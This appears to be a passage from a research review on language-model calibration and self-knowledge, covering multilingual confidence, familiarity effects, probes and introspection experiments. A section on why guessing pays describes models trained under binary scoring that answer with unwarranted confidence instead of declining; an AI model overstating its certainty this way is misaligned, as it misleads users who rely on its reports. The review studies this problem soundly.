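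The models tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. This difference could reflect either familiarity or knowledge, because models also know more about famous subjects. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to fame but was correlated with whether the model had known the fact before seeing the document. That correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. The false document and the coarse scale probably made the ratings noisier, so the true correlation may be stronger.

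Confidence ratings from GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 4 followed fame more closely than knowledge, while Claude's followed both about equally. Stated ratings evidently reflect more than familiarity, though familiarity is often the larger factor.

Another approach is to teach a model new facts and test how well it then judges which questions it can answer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven models on the answers to factual questions, then asked them whether they could answer each question and measured the probability they gave to "yes". Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of the judgement fell in six. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUROC dropped from 0.739 to 0.519, barely above chance.

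If models judged by consulting something like Hart's directory, newly stored facts should appear in it. Apparently they didn't, or the models could no longer use the directory. Training that rewards only answers may also disrupt how a model replies to yes-or-no questions about itself. Further training on the judgement raised the same model's AUROC to 0.790 and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy. Fu and colleagues borrow Koriat's term but say their method doesn't test whether models judge the way people do.

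### Words that prompt a search

When a chatbot can search the web, its decision to search is another sign of whether it treats a question as one it can answer. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested five commercial models on 200 questions with widely known answers and 200 about news from two days in November 2025. As far as the researchers knew, the models' training data ended before those days. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and 1% of the questions with widely known answers.

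The questions also differed in wording, so what looks like good self-knowledge may partly be a response to that difference. A year or a word such as "recent" or "November" appeared in 117 of the news questions and one of the general questions. The two models searched for 98–99% of the news questions with such terms and 77–82% of those without. Mistral Small searched for 34% of the news questions with them and 2% of those without.

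Grok was instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts it didn't know, which may explain why it responded to words about time. GPT-5 mini responded the same way without that instruction. When questions lacked these words, both models still searched for news far more often than for common knowledge, so the wording explains only part of the difference. The rest could come from self-knowledge or from other features of the questions, such as unusually specific details.

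A model that didn't search wasn't always confident. Mistral Small didn't search for 152 of the news questions, and it chose "not enough information" for 90 of those. It may have detected that it lacked the information but still not searched, or it may simply choose that option readily.

The study is small, with one run per question, and the researchers could not reliably tell when Gemini or Claude had searched. Still, it suggests a risk for questions about small languages. A request for a rare word usually doesn't mention time, so a model that relies on references to time to decide when to search may answer from memory when it should look the word up.

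### When familiarity is a good guide

Relying on familiarity is sensible when a model has no other information, because models usually do better on facts that appear in more documents. Koriat makes the same point about people. In the experiment with letter strings, the number of letters people recalled, right or wrong, had a correlation of 0.58 with whether they would recognise the string, compared with 0.55 for their own confidence. The amount recalled is a useful sign because most of what comes to mind is correct.

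Confidence based on familiarity can still be perfectly calibrated on average. A model might give every answer about a famous language the same confidence because the name is familiar. If that confidence happens to equal its overall accuracy, its ECE is zero, even though it is far too confident about the rare words.

Familiarity fails as a cue when a name is common but the detail is not. This happens to people with Yale, and to models when a known name switches off refusal even though the model lacks the fact. Koriat and Levy-Sadot describe worse cases, in which a question brings mostly wrong answers to mind and people feel surest about the answers they are least able to recognise.

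In the basketball results, GPT-3.5 was more accurate and more confident about more famous players, so fame was a reasonable cue to accuracy. The correlation between fame and accuracy was 0.22, with the popularity of the city and the number of joint mentions held constant. In Qwen2 7B, fame was unrelated to accuracy (0.00) but still correlated with higher confidence in wrong answers (0.17). That model was right about only 10% of the players, so there was little variation in accuracy for fame to predict.

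It is less clear that fame makes a rare detail harder to recall. Ni and colleagues grouped facts by how often the subject and the answer are mentioned together, and found that models did better when these joint mentions were numerous relative to the subject's popularity. By that finding, a model would recall the director of an obscure film better than the director of a famous one with the same number of joint mentions. But their correlations show higher accuracy for the better-known films at the same number of joint mentions. The groups may have been too broad, since facts with more joint mentions within a group also tend to have more of them relative to the subject's popularity. Fame can therefore make a model too confident about a rare detail without making its answer less accurate.

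## Does confidence fall where the training text runs out?

Another way to test what confidence reflects is to ask a model the same question in several languages. The fact stays the same, but the amount of text the model could have learned it from varies enormously. If confidence reflects knowledge, it should fall about as much as accuracy does and stay higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If it reflects familiarity, it might also fall, because the words of a Swahili question are less familiar to the model. A drop alone therefore wouldn't show which explanation is right, but if confidence stayed the same while accuracy fell, that would count against the view that it reflects knowledge.

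### GPT-3.5 in six languages

An early test, *Confidently Wrong* (Krause, Tufa and colleagues, 2023), put 1,000 trivia questions to GPT-3.5 in each of six languages. A native speaker of each language corrected the translations, marked the answers, and noted which ones expressed doubt.

| Language | Right | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.1% | 99.0% |
| German | 77.7% | 99.0% |
| Dutch | 73.6% | 99.3% |
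| Spanish | 70.0% | 97.9% |
| Hindi | 13.0% | 100% |
| Amharic | 0.5% | 27.8% |

The low figure for Amharic is not a sign of caution, because the other 72% of the answers were unintelligible.

Krause and colleagues also looked at the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its answers. These probabilities were correlated with accuracy in every language except Hindi, where users most needed a warning, though the correlation was weak in English (0.23). Outside Hindi, the probabilities therefore contained some information that the wording didn't.

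### Llama's confidence in Yoruba

GPT-3.5 is now many generations old. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) measured confidence in eight families of open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its main test gave each model 1,000 four-choice exam questions in each of 15 languages, using human translations. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen answer.

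The figures for Llama 3.1 8B show how average confidence can fall while becoming less useful.

| Language | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | 68.0% | 44.2% |
| Portuguese | 50.4% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 40.6% |
| Hindi | 39.9% | 31.7% | 34.1% | 30.1% |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | 34.2% | 30.3% |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 29.4% | 31.5% | 28.7% |

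Average confidence fell about as much as accuracy did, as one would expect if confidence reflected knowledge. But in English the model was 24 percentage points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, and in Yoruba only 3 points. Its confidence in a Yoruba answer was therefore little help in judging whether that answer was right.

Multiple-choice questions can easily produce a drop like this even if the model has no self-knowledge. When a model can't understand a question, its probabilities for the four letters tend to even out near 25% each, which is also the accuracy of random guessing. Open-ended questions don't have this built-in limit. When Zhou and colleagues gave the same model open-ended trivia questions, its accuracy fell from 52% in English to 18% in Japanese, and the ECE of its stated confidence rose from 0.27 to 0.56.

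Other models didn't become cautious even on the multiple-choice questions. Aya, a model built to handle many languages, averaged 77% confidence but 49% accuracy, and it was overconfident in English too.

### When accuracy is near chance

Some models did far worse than random guessing in some languages. Mistral 7B got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right, although picking letters at random would have given about 25%. Ignorance can't explain a score that low, so the model probably failed to answer in the expected form. Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration figures for any language where accuracy is at or below chance.

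The published averages include languages in which the model scored 25% or less. The table shows the averages recalculated without those languages. As in the study, the low-resource languages are Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba, and the high-resource languages are English and eight others.

| Model | Accuracy, high | Accuracy, low | ECE, high | ECE, low | AUROC, high | AUROC, low |
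|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 36.3% | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Aya | 51.7% | 38.0% | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.3% | 32.6% | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.9% | 41.7% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Phi-4 | 61.6% | 32.5% | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 40.5% | 26.7% | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

All six models were less accurate, worse calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in the low-resource languages. The comparison is rough, though, because only two low-resource languages remain for Mistral, and DeepSeek's accuracy in its remaining three is barely above chance.

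The AUROC figures are more trustworthy than the ECE figures, some of which look too high. Since nearly all of Mistral's Bengali answers were wrong, its ECE there should about equal its average confidence, and its Brier score should about equal the average of its squared confidence. An average of squares can't be smaller than the square of the average, but the reported Brier score is 0.117, while the square of the reported ECE (0.497) is 0.247. The ECE calculation may have given small groups of answers the same weight as large ones. AUROC doesn't involve groups, so this problem can't affect it.

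A second test, of reading comprehension in 122 language varieties, shows why a low ECE can be misleading. Llama's ECE was 0.040 in English, where it got 88% of the questions right, and 0.024 in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, where it got 32% right. A model that is guessing nearly every answer can get a low ECE by giving them all the same low confidence. In Oromo, Llama's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 compared with 0.88 in English. AUROC tended to be higher in languages with more pages in Common Crawl (a correlation of 0.66).

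### Recent models with high accuracy

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) avoids the problem of near-chance accuracy because it tested much better models. The 25 models had 26 to 57 billion parameters, and their accuracy in English ranged from 87% to 91%. They were "decision models", which developers train to give a probability for each option so that other software can act on it. For example, a customer-service program might use one to choose a department for a request, and pass the request to a person when the probability is too low. Du and colleagues compared the models' answers to the same questions in English and 13 other languages.

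The table gives the average change from English in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers found the lowest confidence threshold at which each model's accepted answers were 95% accurate in English, then applied it to the other languages.

| Language | Accuracy | Confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
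| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Confidence did fall, but on average only half as far as accuracy. A company that set its confidence threshold in English to allow 5% errors would get 10% in Tamil without any warning.

Rescaling can fix only part of this. Du and colleagues used 500 marked examples per language to adjust how widely each model spread its probabilities, which reduced the ECE from 0.041 to 0.029. But AUROC had also fallen, from 0.895 to 0.853 in Tamil, and rescaling largely preserves the order of the answers. Restoring 95% accuracy in Tamil meant accepting only 60% of the models' answers, compared with 85% in English.

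Whether a threshold set in one language works in another also matters for models that reason in writing before they answer. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods of estimating uncertainty in such models across 22 languages, including low-resource ones. The study used questions that people had prepared and did not use another model to mark the answers, because that model's mistakes could distort the comparison.

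The size of the loss depended heavily on which general-purpose model the developers started from. In Tamil, models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points of accuracy and became 5.3 points more overconfident. Those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0 points and became 1.5 points more overconfident. The general-purpose models differed in the same way before the developers trained them to make decisions, so the difference probably came from their earlier training.

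The real gap may be larger than these averages. Du and colleagues produced about a fifth of the questions in other languages by translating with a language model. The decision models lost only 0.6 points on those questions, compared with 4.1 on questions that people had translated or written. On identical reading questions in Tamil, the loss was 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 with machine translations. Machine translations probably stay closer to the English wording, so tests that depend on them can make a model look better in a language than it is.

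### Recalling a fact and reading a passage

The mismatch between accuracy and confidence was much larger on questions about academic subjects than on questions that required reasoning. On the reasoning questions, both fell by 1.4 points. On the academic questions, which mostly require stored knowledge, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3. In Tamil, accuracy on the academic questions fell by 20 points, and the models became 8.4 points more overconfident. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the questions that depend most on what the training text covers.

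*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in much smaller models, tested in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The researchers measured how well low confidence in a model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters identified the errors that a larger model would correct. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance, the score was 0.705 when the task was identifying a text's topic, 0.612 for reading comprehension and 0.510 for knowledge questions. A model can be unsure because a passage is hard to follow, but it may have no similar cue when it lacks a fact.

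These models got only 15% to 21% of the knowledge questions right, so they may have had little knowledge for their confidence to reflect. The test is also narrower than a test of right and wrong answers, since the larger model made some of the same errors.

### Questions about one country's culture

All the questions so far have been translations of the same material, which might favor English because most of the relevant text is in English. *MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated questions of general interest from questions about a particular culture. Its main experiments tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai.

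The general questions covered trivia, science, common sense and school mathematics. Averaged over three ways of measuring confidence, GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.23 in English, about 0.30 in Chinese, Japanese and French, and 0.41 in Thai. Its AUROC stayed between 0.68 and 0.71 across the five languages. Llama was also better calibrated in English than in Thai, but no better than in French. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that AUROC fell as well. Xue and colleagues class Thai as middle-resource and the other four languages as high-resource, so the lack of a low-resource language may explain why AUROC did not fall. Many of their questions were open-ended, which may also have contributed.

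GPT-4 wrote the cultural questions, which cover the history, geography, customs and celebrities of Britain and the United States, China, Japan, France and Thailand. After removing faulty translations, the researchers had 857 questions, each in all five languages. The table gives Llama's results on the whole collection, with confidence calculated from token probabilities. In the last row, the model first identified the culture a question was about, then answered in that culture's language.

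| Language of the question | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.7% | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| French | 60.9% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Chinese | 60.2% | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Japanese | 44.6% | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Thai | 35.2% | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Language of the culture | 79.5% | 0.10 | 0.77 |

Asking in the matching language worked best on all three measures, but only slightly better than always asking in English. One might expect a larger advantage if local facts appeared only in local text. But GPT-4 wrote the questions, so they were probably about well-known facts that also appeared in Llama's English training text. The result might be different for questions about, say, a singer unknown outside Thailand.

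The Thai row suggests that confidence falls much less than accuracy. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence in Thai was about 76%, but it was right only 35% of the time. The same calculation for English gives about 90% confidence and 78% accuracy. On that assumption, accuracy was 42 points lower in Thai than in English, and confidence only 14 points lower. The AUROC was no lower in Thai, so the model's confidence, though mostly too high, still helped to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

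### What instruction-tuning does

One possible cause is instruction-tuning, in which developers train a model on example requests and good responses so that it follows instructions. Most of the examples are in English or other major languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three models on such data and tested them on multiple-choice questions in 42 languages. The table gives accuracy and ECE, averaged over the languages, for one of their training sets.

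| Model | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6%, 0.051 | 37.2%, 0.317 | 37.0%, 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4%, 0.041 | 37.2%, 0.053 | 37.4%, 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1%, 0.023 | 43.9%, 0.071 | 43.8%, 0.032 |

After tuning, the models became more confident even in languages missing from the tuning data. In Yoruba, for instance, their confidence rose but their accuracy didn't. Tuning had apparently made the models more confident in general, and this effect carried over to other languages better than any gain in knowledge did.

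In Huang and colleagues' second test, which covered 29 languages, Gemma's average accuracy rose from 13.7% to 25.3%, and Mistral became slightly better calibrated after tuning. This test doesn't fully support their description of the accuracy gains as marginal or non-existent. The pattern is clearer in the 42-language test and in individual languages such as Yoruba than across all the results.

Label smoothing, the remedy in the last column, changes what the model is aiming for in training. Normally, the target is a probability of 1 for the right token and 0 for all the others. With a smoothing rate of β and *K* possible tokens, the targets become

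right token: 1 − β + β/*K*

every other token: β/*K*

If there were only four possible tokens and β were 0.1, the targets would be 0.925 for the right one and 0.025 for each of the others. Putting nearly all the probability on one token now raises the loss, so training no longer pushes the model toward complete certainty. Huang and colleagues applied this method only to the instruction data, but it also reduced overconfidence in the other languages.

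Smoothing mainly lowers a model's confidence in general, without teaching it which of its Yoruba answers are right. Huang and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their results can't show whether the model's confidence became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The benefit may not extend to newer models either. When Du and colleagues tried label smoothing on Gemma 4, overconfidence outside English grew slightly more than it did without smoothing, though the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. Yang et al. (2026), in *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, recommend the more direct remedy of including a small number of machine-translated examples in training, which they found improved calibration outside English.

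### Why guessing pays

Test scoring may also encourage models to answer when they should decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points more on average than declining. Developers who choose training methods by these scores will tend to produce models that guess.

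Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should tell the model how sure it needs to be and penalise errors accordingly. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so the 10% guess is now worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points.

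The incentive to guess matters most on subjects where a model is least accurate. GPT-3.5 scored 13% on the Hindi questions by answering nearly all of them, and declining when it was unsure could only have lowered that score. This incentive explains why a model would answer instead of declining, but it doesn't fully explain overconfidence. A model could guess and still report a 13% chance of being right without losing points, because these tests don't score confidence.

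### A signal that carries over between languages

If tuning and scoring have distorted models' reported confidence, their internal layers might still contain a better signal. Zhou and colleagues looked for one by applying a model's output step to its earlier layers and measuring the probability each layer assigned to the model's final answer. Calibration improved up to the final layer in English, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier and then got worse. The researchers suspect that training dominated by English adapts the final layer to English at the expense of other languages.

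AUROC is stronger evidence than ECE here, because a model can't improve its AUROC by giving every answer low confidence. Averaged over 15 languages, the best layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for the final layer. In the 8-billion-parameter version, AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.71. In Aya it fell slightly, so not every model has a better signal in an earlier layer. Finding the right layers also required about 500 labelled examples for each language.

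Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tried to do without examples in the language being tested. They trained a probe on the internal state of a model after it had answered questions in French, then used the probe on other languages without changing it. The probe combines the model's layers into one vector and turns this into a probability that the answer is right:

confidence = σ(*v* · Σ *a*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*)

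*h*ₗ is the model's state at layer *l*, and *a*ₗ is the weight of that layer. The vector *v* and the number *b* are the same for every answer, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe learns *a*, *v* and *b* from the French answers.

The table compares the French probe with two ordinary measures of confidence in Qwen3 8B, on open-ended trivia questions. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

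| Confidence measure | Spanish (18% right) | Russian (13% right) | Japanese (12% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-trained probe | 0.82, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.16 | 0.64, 0.16 |
| Token probabilities | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.79, 0.62 | 0.81, 0.56 |
| Stated percentage | 0.75, 0.59 | 0.72, 0.61 | 0.67, 0.72 |

The French probe worked about as well in Spanish and Russian as in French, where its AUROC was 0.82, so part of what distinguishes the model's right answers from its wrong ones must be similar in all three languages. The probe worked much less well in Japanese. A probe trained on Japanese answers reached about 0.87, so the model had a strong signal in Japanese too, but the French probe missed most of it.

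*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that internal features it linked to uncertainty in Qwen3 4B's English answers carried over to Chinese and Italian, although the model was overconfident in those languages too.

In Kyriakou and colleagues' results, the token probabilities separated right from wrong answers as well in Japanese as in Spanish, so that information had reached the model's output, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. The percentages the model stated were less well calibrated still, and they were also worse at separating right from wrong answers. If the calibration error in the stated percentages was all overconfidence, the model's stated confidence was about 84% for its Japanese answers and 77% for its Spanish ones, although it was right less often in Japanese. On a second set of questions, however, the stated percentages separated right from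 wrong answers about as well as the token probabilities did in all three languages.

Llama's final layer lagged further behind its earlier ones in languages with less text, which suggests that more information is lost in those languages. But nobody has shown that a probe trained in French would recover it in Yoruba. Kyriakou and colleagues tested six fairly well-resourced languages and expect their probe to do worse in languages that are less common in the training text or less like French. They also used translations of the same questions in every language, so the probe may have partly learned which kinds of question are hard for the model in any language.

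## What good calibration can and cannot prove about self-knowledge

A model's confidence can be well calibrated even if the model cannot detect whether it has the answer to a particular question. It only needs a rough estimate of how often it is right about each subject.

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions about world capitals and gets 90 right, then answers 100 about Klingon vocabulary and gets 30 right. It gives every answer about capitals 90% confidence and every Klingon answer 30%. Its confidence matches its accuracy on both subjects, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.

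Its AUROC over all 200 answers also looks good. Of the 120 right answers, 75% are about capitals, and of the 80 wrong answers, 87.5% are about Klingon. A random right answer therefore has higher confidence than a random wrong one 0.75 × 0.875 ≈ 65.6% of the time. They tie 31.3% of the time, and ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.656 + 0.313/2 ≈ 0.81. Within each subject, however, every answer has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

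The Brier score splits into three parts that make this easier to see:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with the same confidence. It is 0 here. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is 60%, and both groups are 30 points away from it, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Base uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15, and all of the resolution comes from the difference in accuracy between the subjects.

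Suppose a second model has the same accuracy but varies its confidence in the Klingon answers. It gives 40 of them 60% confidence, and 24 of those are right. It gives the other 60 answers 10% confidence, and 6 of those are right.

| Confidence in Klingon answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, Klingon only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every answer | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
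| 60% or 10% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

These models have the same ECE, although only the second one's confidence helps a user who wants a Klingon word. Even the second model may have no self-knowledge. If common words like "ship" are easier than words like "spoon" for every language model, it could assign 60% confidence to common words and 10% to the rest.

Real results can hide the same weakness. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which compares confidence across subjects in 33 models, reports an overall AUROC of 0.712 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model scored 0.889 on applied subjects but 0.485, about chance, on natural science. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) avoids the problem by calculating each measure within each subject and then averaging, because easy subjects would otherwise dominate the result.

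### Calibrated confidence from an outside model

Good calibration does not require self-knowledge, because one model can give well-calibrated estimates of whether another model's answers are correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 8B on a record of which answers eight models had got right and wrong. They then had it estimate how likely answers from Qwen3 32B, a larger model that was not among the eight, were to be correct. Its estimates had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.029, lower than the 0.073 for Qwen3 32B's own token probabilities.

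The outside model could read the answers, so it may have recognised some of the mistakes. Xiao and colleagues therefore also trained models to predict success from the question alone. Llama 3 70B was 77.6% accurate at predicting whether it would answer an exam question correctly, and Qwen2.5 72B was 78.2% accurate at predicting whether Llama would. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little special information about their own correctness.

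That comparison is weak evidence about which model has better information. Llama answered 78.3% of the exam questions correctly, so a predictor that expected success every time would have done about as well as either model. The results for Qwen3 32B are more informative because they show that a record of past performance is enough to produce good calibration.

### What the question alone gives away

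Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to subtract whatever a predictor can learn from the question. They first trained a probe to read Llama 3 8B's internal state just before it answered and predict whether the answer would be right. They then trained a similar probe on the output of a small text encoder that had read only the question. With 22.7 million parameters, the encoder can recognise a question's subject and form but holds few facts, and it has no access to Llama. The estimate of self-knowledge is

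AUROC using Llama's internal state − AUROC using the question alone

The table gives the results on ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions.

| Test questions | Question alone | Llama's internal state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subjects as in training | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| New subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |

On familiar subjects, the question alone accounted for about 84% of the probe's advantage over chance. Llama got nearly everything right on some subjects and nearly everything wrong on others, so a predictor could do well by identifying the subject, as the first model did in the invented example. This stopped working on new subjects, where the question accounted for only 37% of a much smaller advantage.

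The difference is only a rough measure of self-knowledge. AUROC can't exceed 1, which leaves less room for a difference when the question-only score is already high. The encoder is also too small to store how famous most people and places are. If Llama's internal state reflects the fame of a name, this calculation counts that as self-knowledge, although it may be the familiarity that Koriat and Levy-Sadot found in people.

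Token probabilities worked better on new subjects when Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word. With that instruction, their AUROC was 0.692 on familiar subjects and 0.731 on new ones, slightly higher than the probe's 0.703. Without it, their AUROC fell from 0.710 on familiar subjects to 0.595 on new ones. A one-word answer probably puts the model's probability on the fact itself instead of spreading it over different ways to begin a sentence.

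Seo and colleagues also criticise a test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The correct response is the same for every model, regardless of its knowledge of mountains. A high score therefore shows that a model understands the question, which is a different skill from detecting a gap in its own knowledge.

### A game with a teammate

Another weakness of confidence ratings is that a model may simply imitate how people express confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids ratings by adapting experiments in which animals can skip a trial when unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The goal is for the two to get as many questions right as possible. A model with self-knowledge should pass its teammate the questions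 it would get wrong itself.

The game used 447 difficult science questions and 500 questions about obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. Ackerman had tested each model on the same questions beforehand to see which it could answer. To rule out cues to difficulty, the analysis controlled for subject, answer type, length, the share of characters that weren't letters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For some models, it also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

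After these controls, many of the models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly before, but the effect was small. The highest partial correlation (the correlation left after accounting for the controls) was about 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the remaining variation. When Ackerman replaced earlier correctness with the spread of the model's earlier answer probabilities, the correlation rose to nearly 0.5 for the best model. A model can be sure of a wrong answer, so this is a fairer test of whether it uses the uncertainty it has.

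Cues to difficulty often influenced the decision at least as much as the model's own uncertainty did. They also misled several models, which passed more often on questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual questions.

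Some of the models may have known more than their choices showed. OpenAI's models were reluctant to pass even when the teammate was clearly better. When models did answer, their answers differed from those they gave in the earlier test nearly 30% of the time, so the earlier result did not reliably predict what they could answer during the game.

In a second game, Ackerman told each model that its earlier answer was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing it the earlier answer. To avoid repeating itself, the model had to work out what it would have said. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 changed their answers more often than they did when told the earlier answer had been lost, and neither random guessing nor choosing implausible options explained the difference. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. This ability resembles the limited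 self-knowledge in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration.

### Do models consult their own grammar?

A model that explains a language's grammar might be reporting the knowledge it uses to write sentences, or it might be drawing on separate knowledge from textbooks. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this in English with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here" do, and measured each model's preference in two ways:

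direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2"), after a question about which sentence is better

They averaged the stated preference over both orders of the sentences, so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out.

If a model can report its own grammatical knowledge, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match another model's. Models with similar training will also match each other fairly well, so the best comparison is with a model trained almost identically. For this, Song and colleagues used versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training.

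The models were good at choosing the grammatical sentence by either method, but the strength of their preferences differed greatly between methods. On the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. A model's statements predicted its own direct preferences no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found the same when they asked the models which of two words was more likely to come next, even in nonsense text, where there was no correct answer for the models to agree on.

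With correlations this low, a small advantage would be hard to detect, and newer models might do better. Still, the result suggests that good answers to grammar questions are poor evidence that a model draws on what it uses to write. If the same is true of Klingon, a model's confidence in its explanation of word order could be justified without being evidence that its Klingon sentences are correct.

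### Privileged access and second-order computation

The comparison with a near-twin tests for what philosophers call privileged access. A person can tell that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the problem of testing for this in models, using the example of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model can write a sentence and then correctly report whether its temperature was high or low, but another model that reads the sentence can do this just as well, because high-temperature text looks strange. The first model's report therefore doesn't demonstrate privileged access.

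Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own internal states, such as that it guessed an answer, and uses that representation in its report. An accurate report isn't enough to show this, because a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a model's internal state get too large could be accurate without representing the state in that sense.

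Singh and colleagues re-examined two experiments that seemed to show privileged access. In one, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal response to each. After seeing some labelled examples, the model correctly labelled new sentences, apparently by observing its own responses. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the initial representations of the words, before the model had processed them in context, and these did as well as the model or better. When Singh's team made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

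In the other experiment, the prompt contradicted what the model had learned, for example with the claim that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its internal state favoured each answer.

| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, learned answer | Llama 3 70B, prompt's answer | Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | Gemma 3 27B, prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
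| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier that sees only "France" and "Rome" | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

The classifier received two names and none of the conflicting text, yet it was at least as accurate as the model. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on properties such as how common the names are. If so, the model's apparent self-knowledge was largely an effect of familiarity.

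Another kind of experiment guarantees privileged access by altering a model's internal state directly and asking the model whether it notices. Singh and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could often tell altered runs from normal ones. The researchers then added runs that left the internal state alone but included a strange instruction in the prompt, such as telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. The models often reported these as internal alterations too, and still failed to tell the two apart when "altered prompt" was one of the options. They may have detected only that something was unusual. A model's low confidence when answering an odd-looking Klingon question could have a similar cause.

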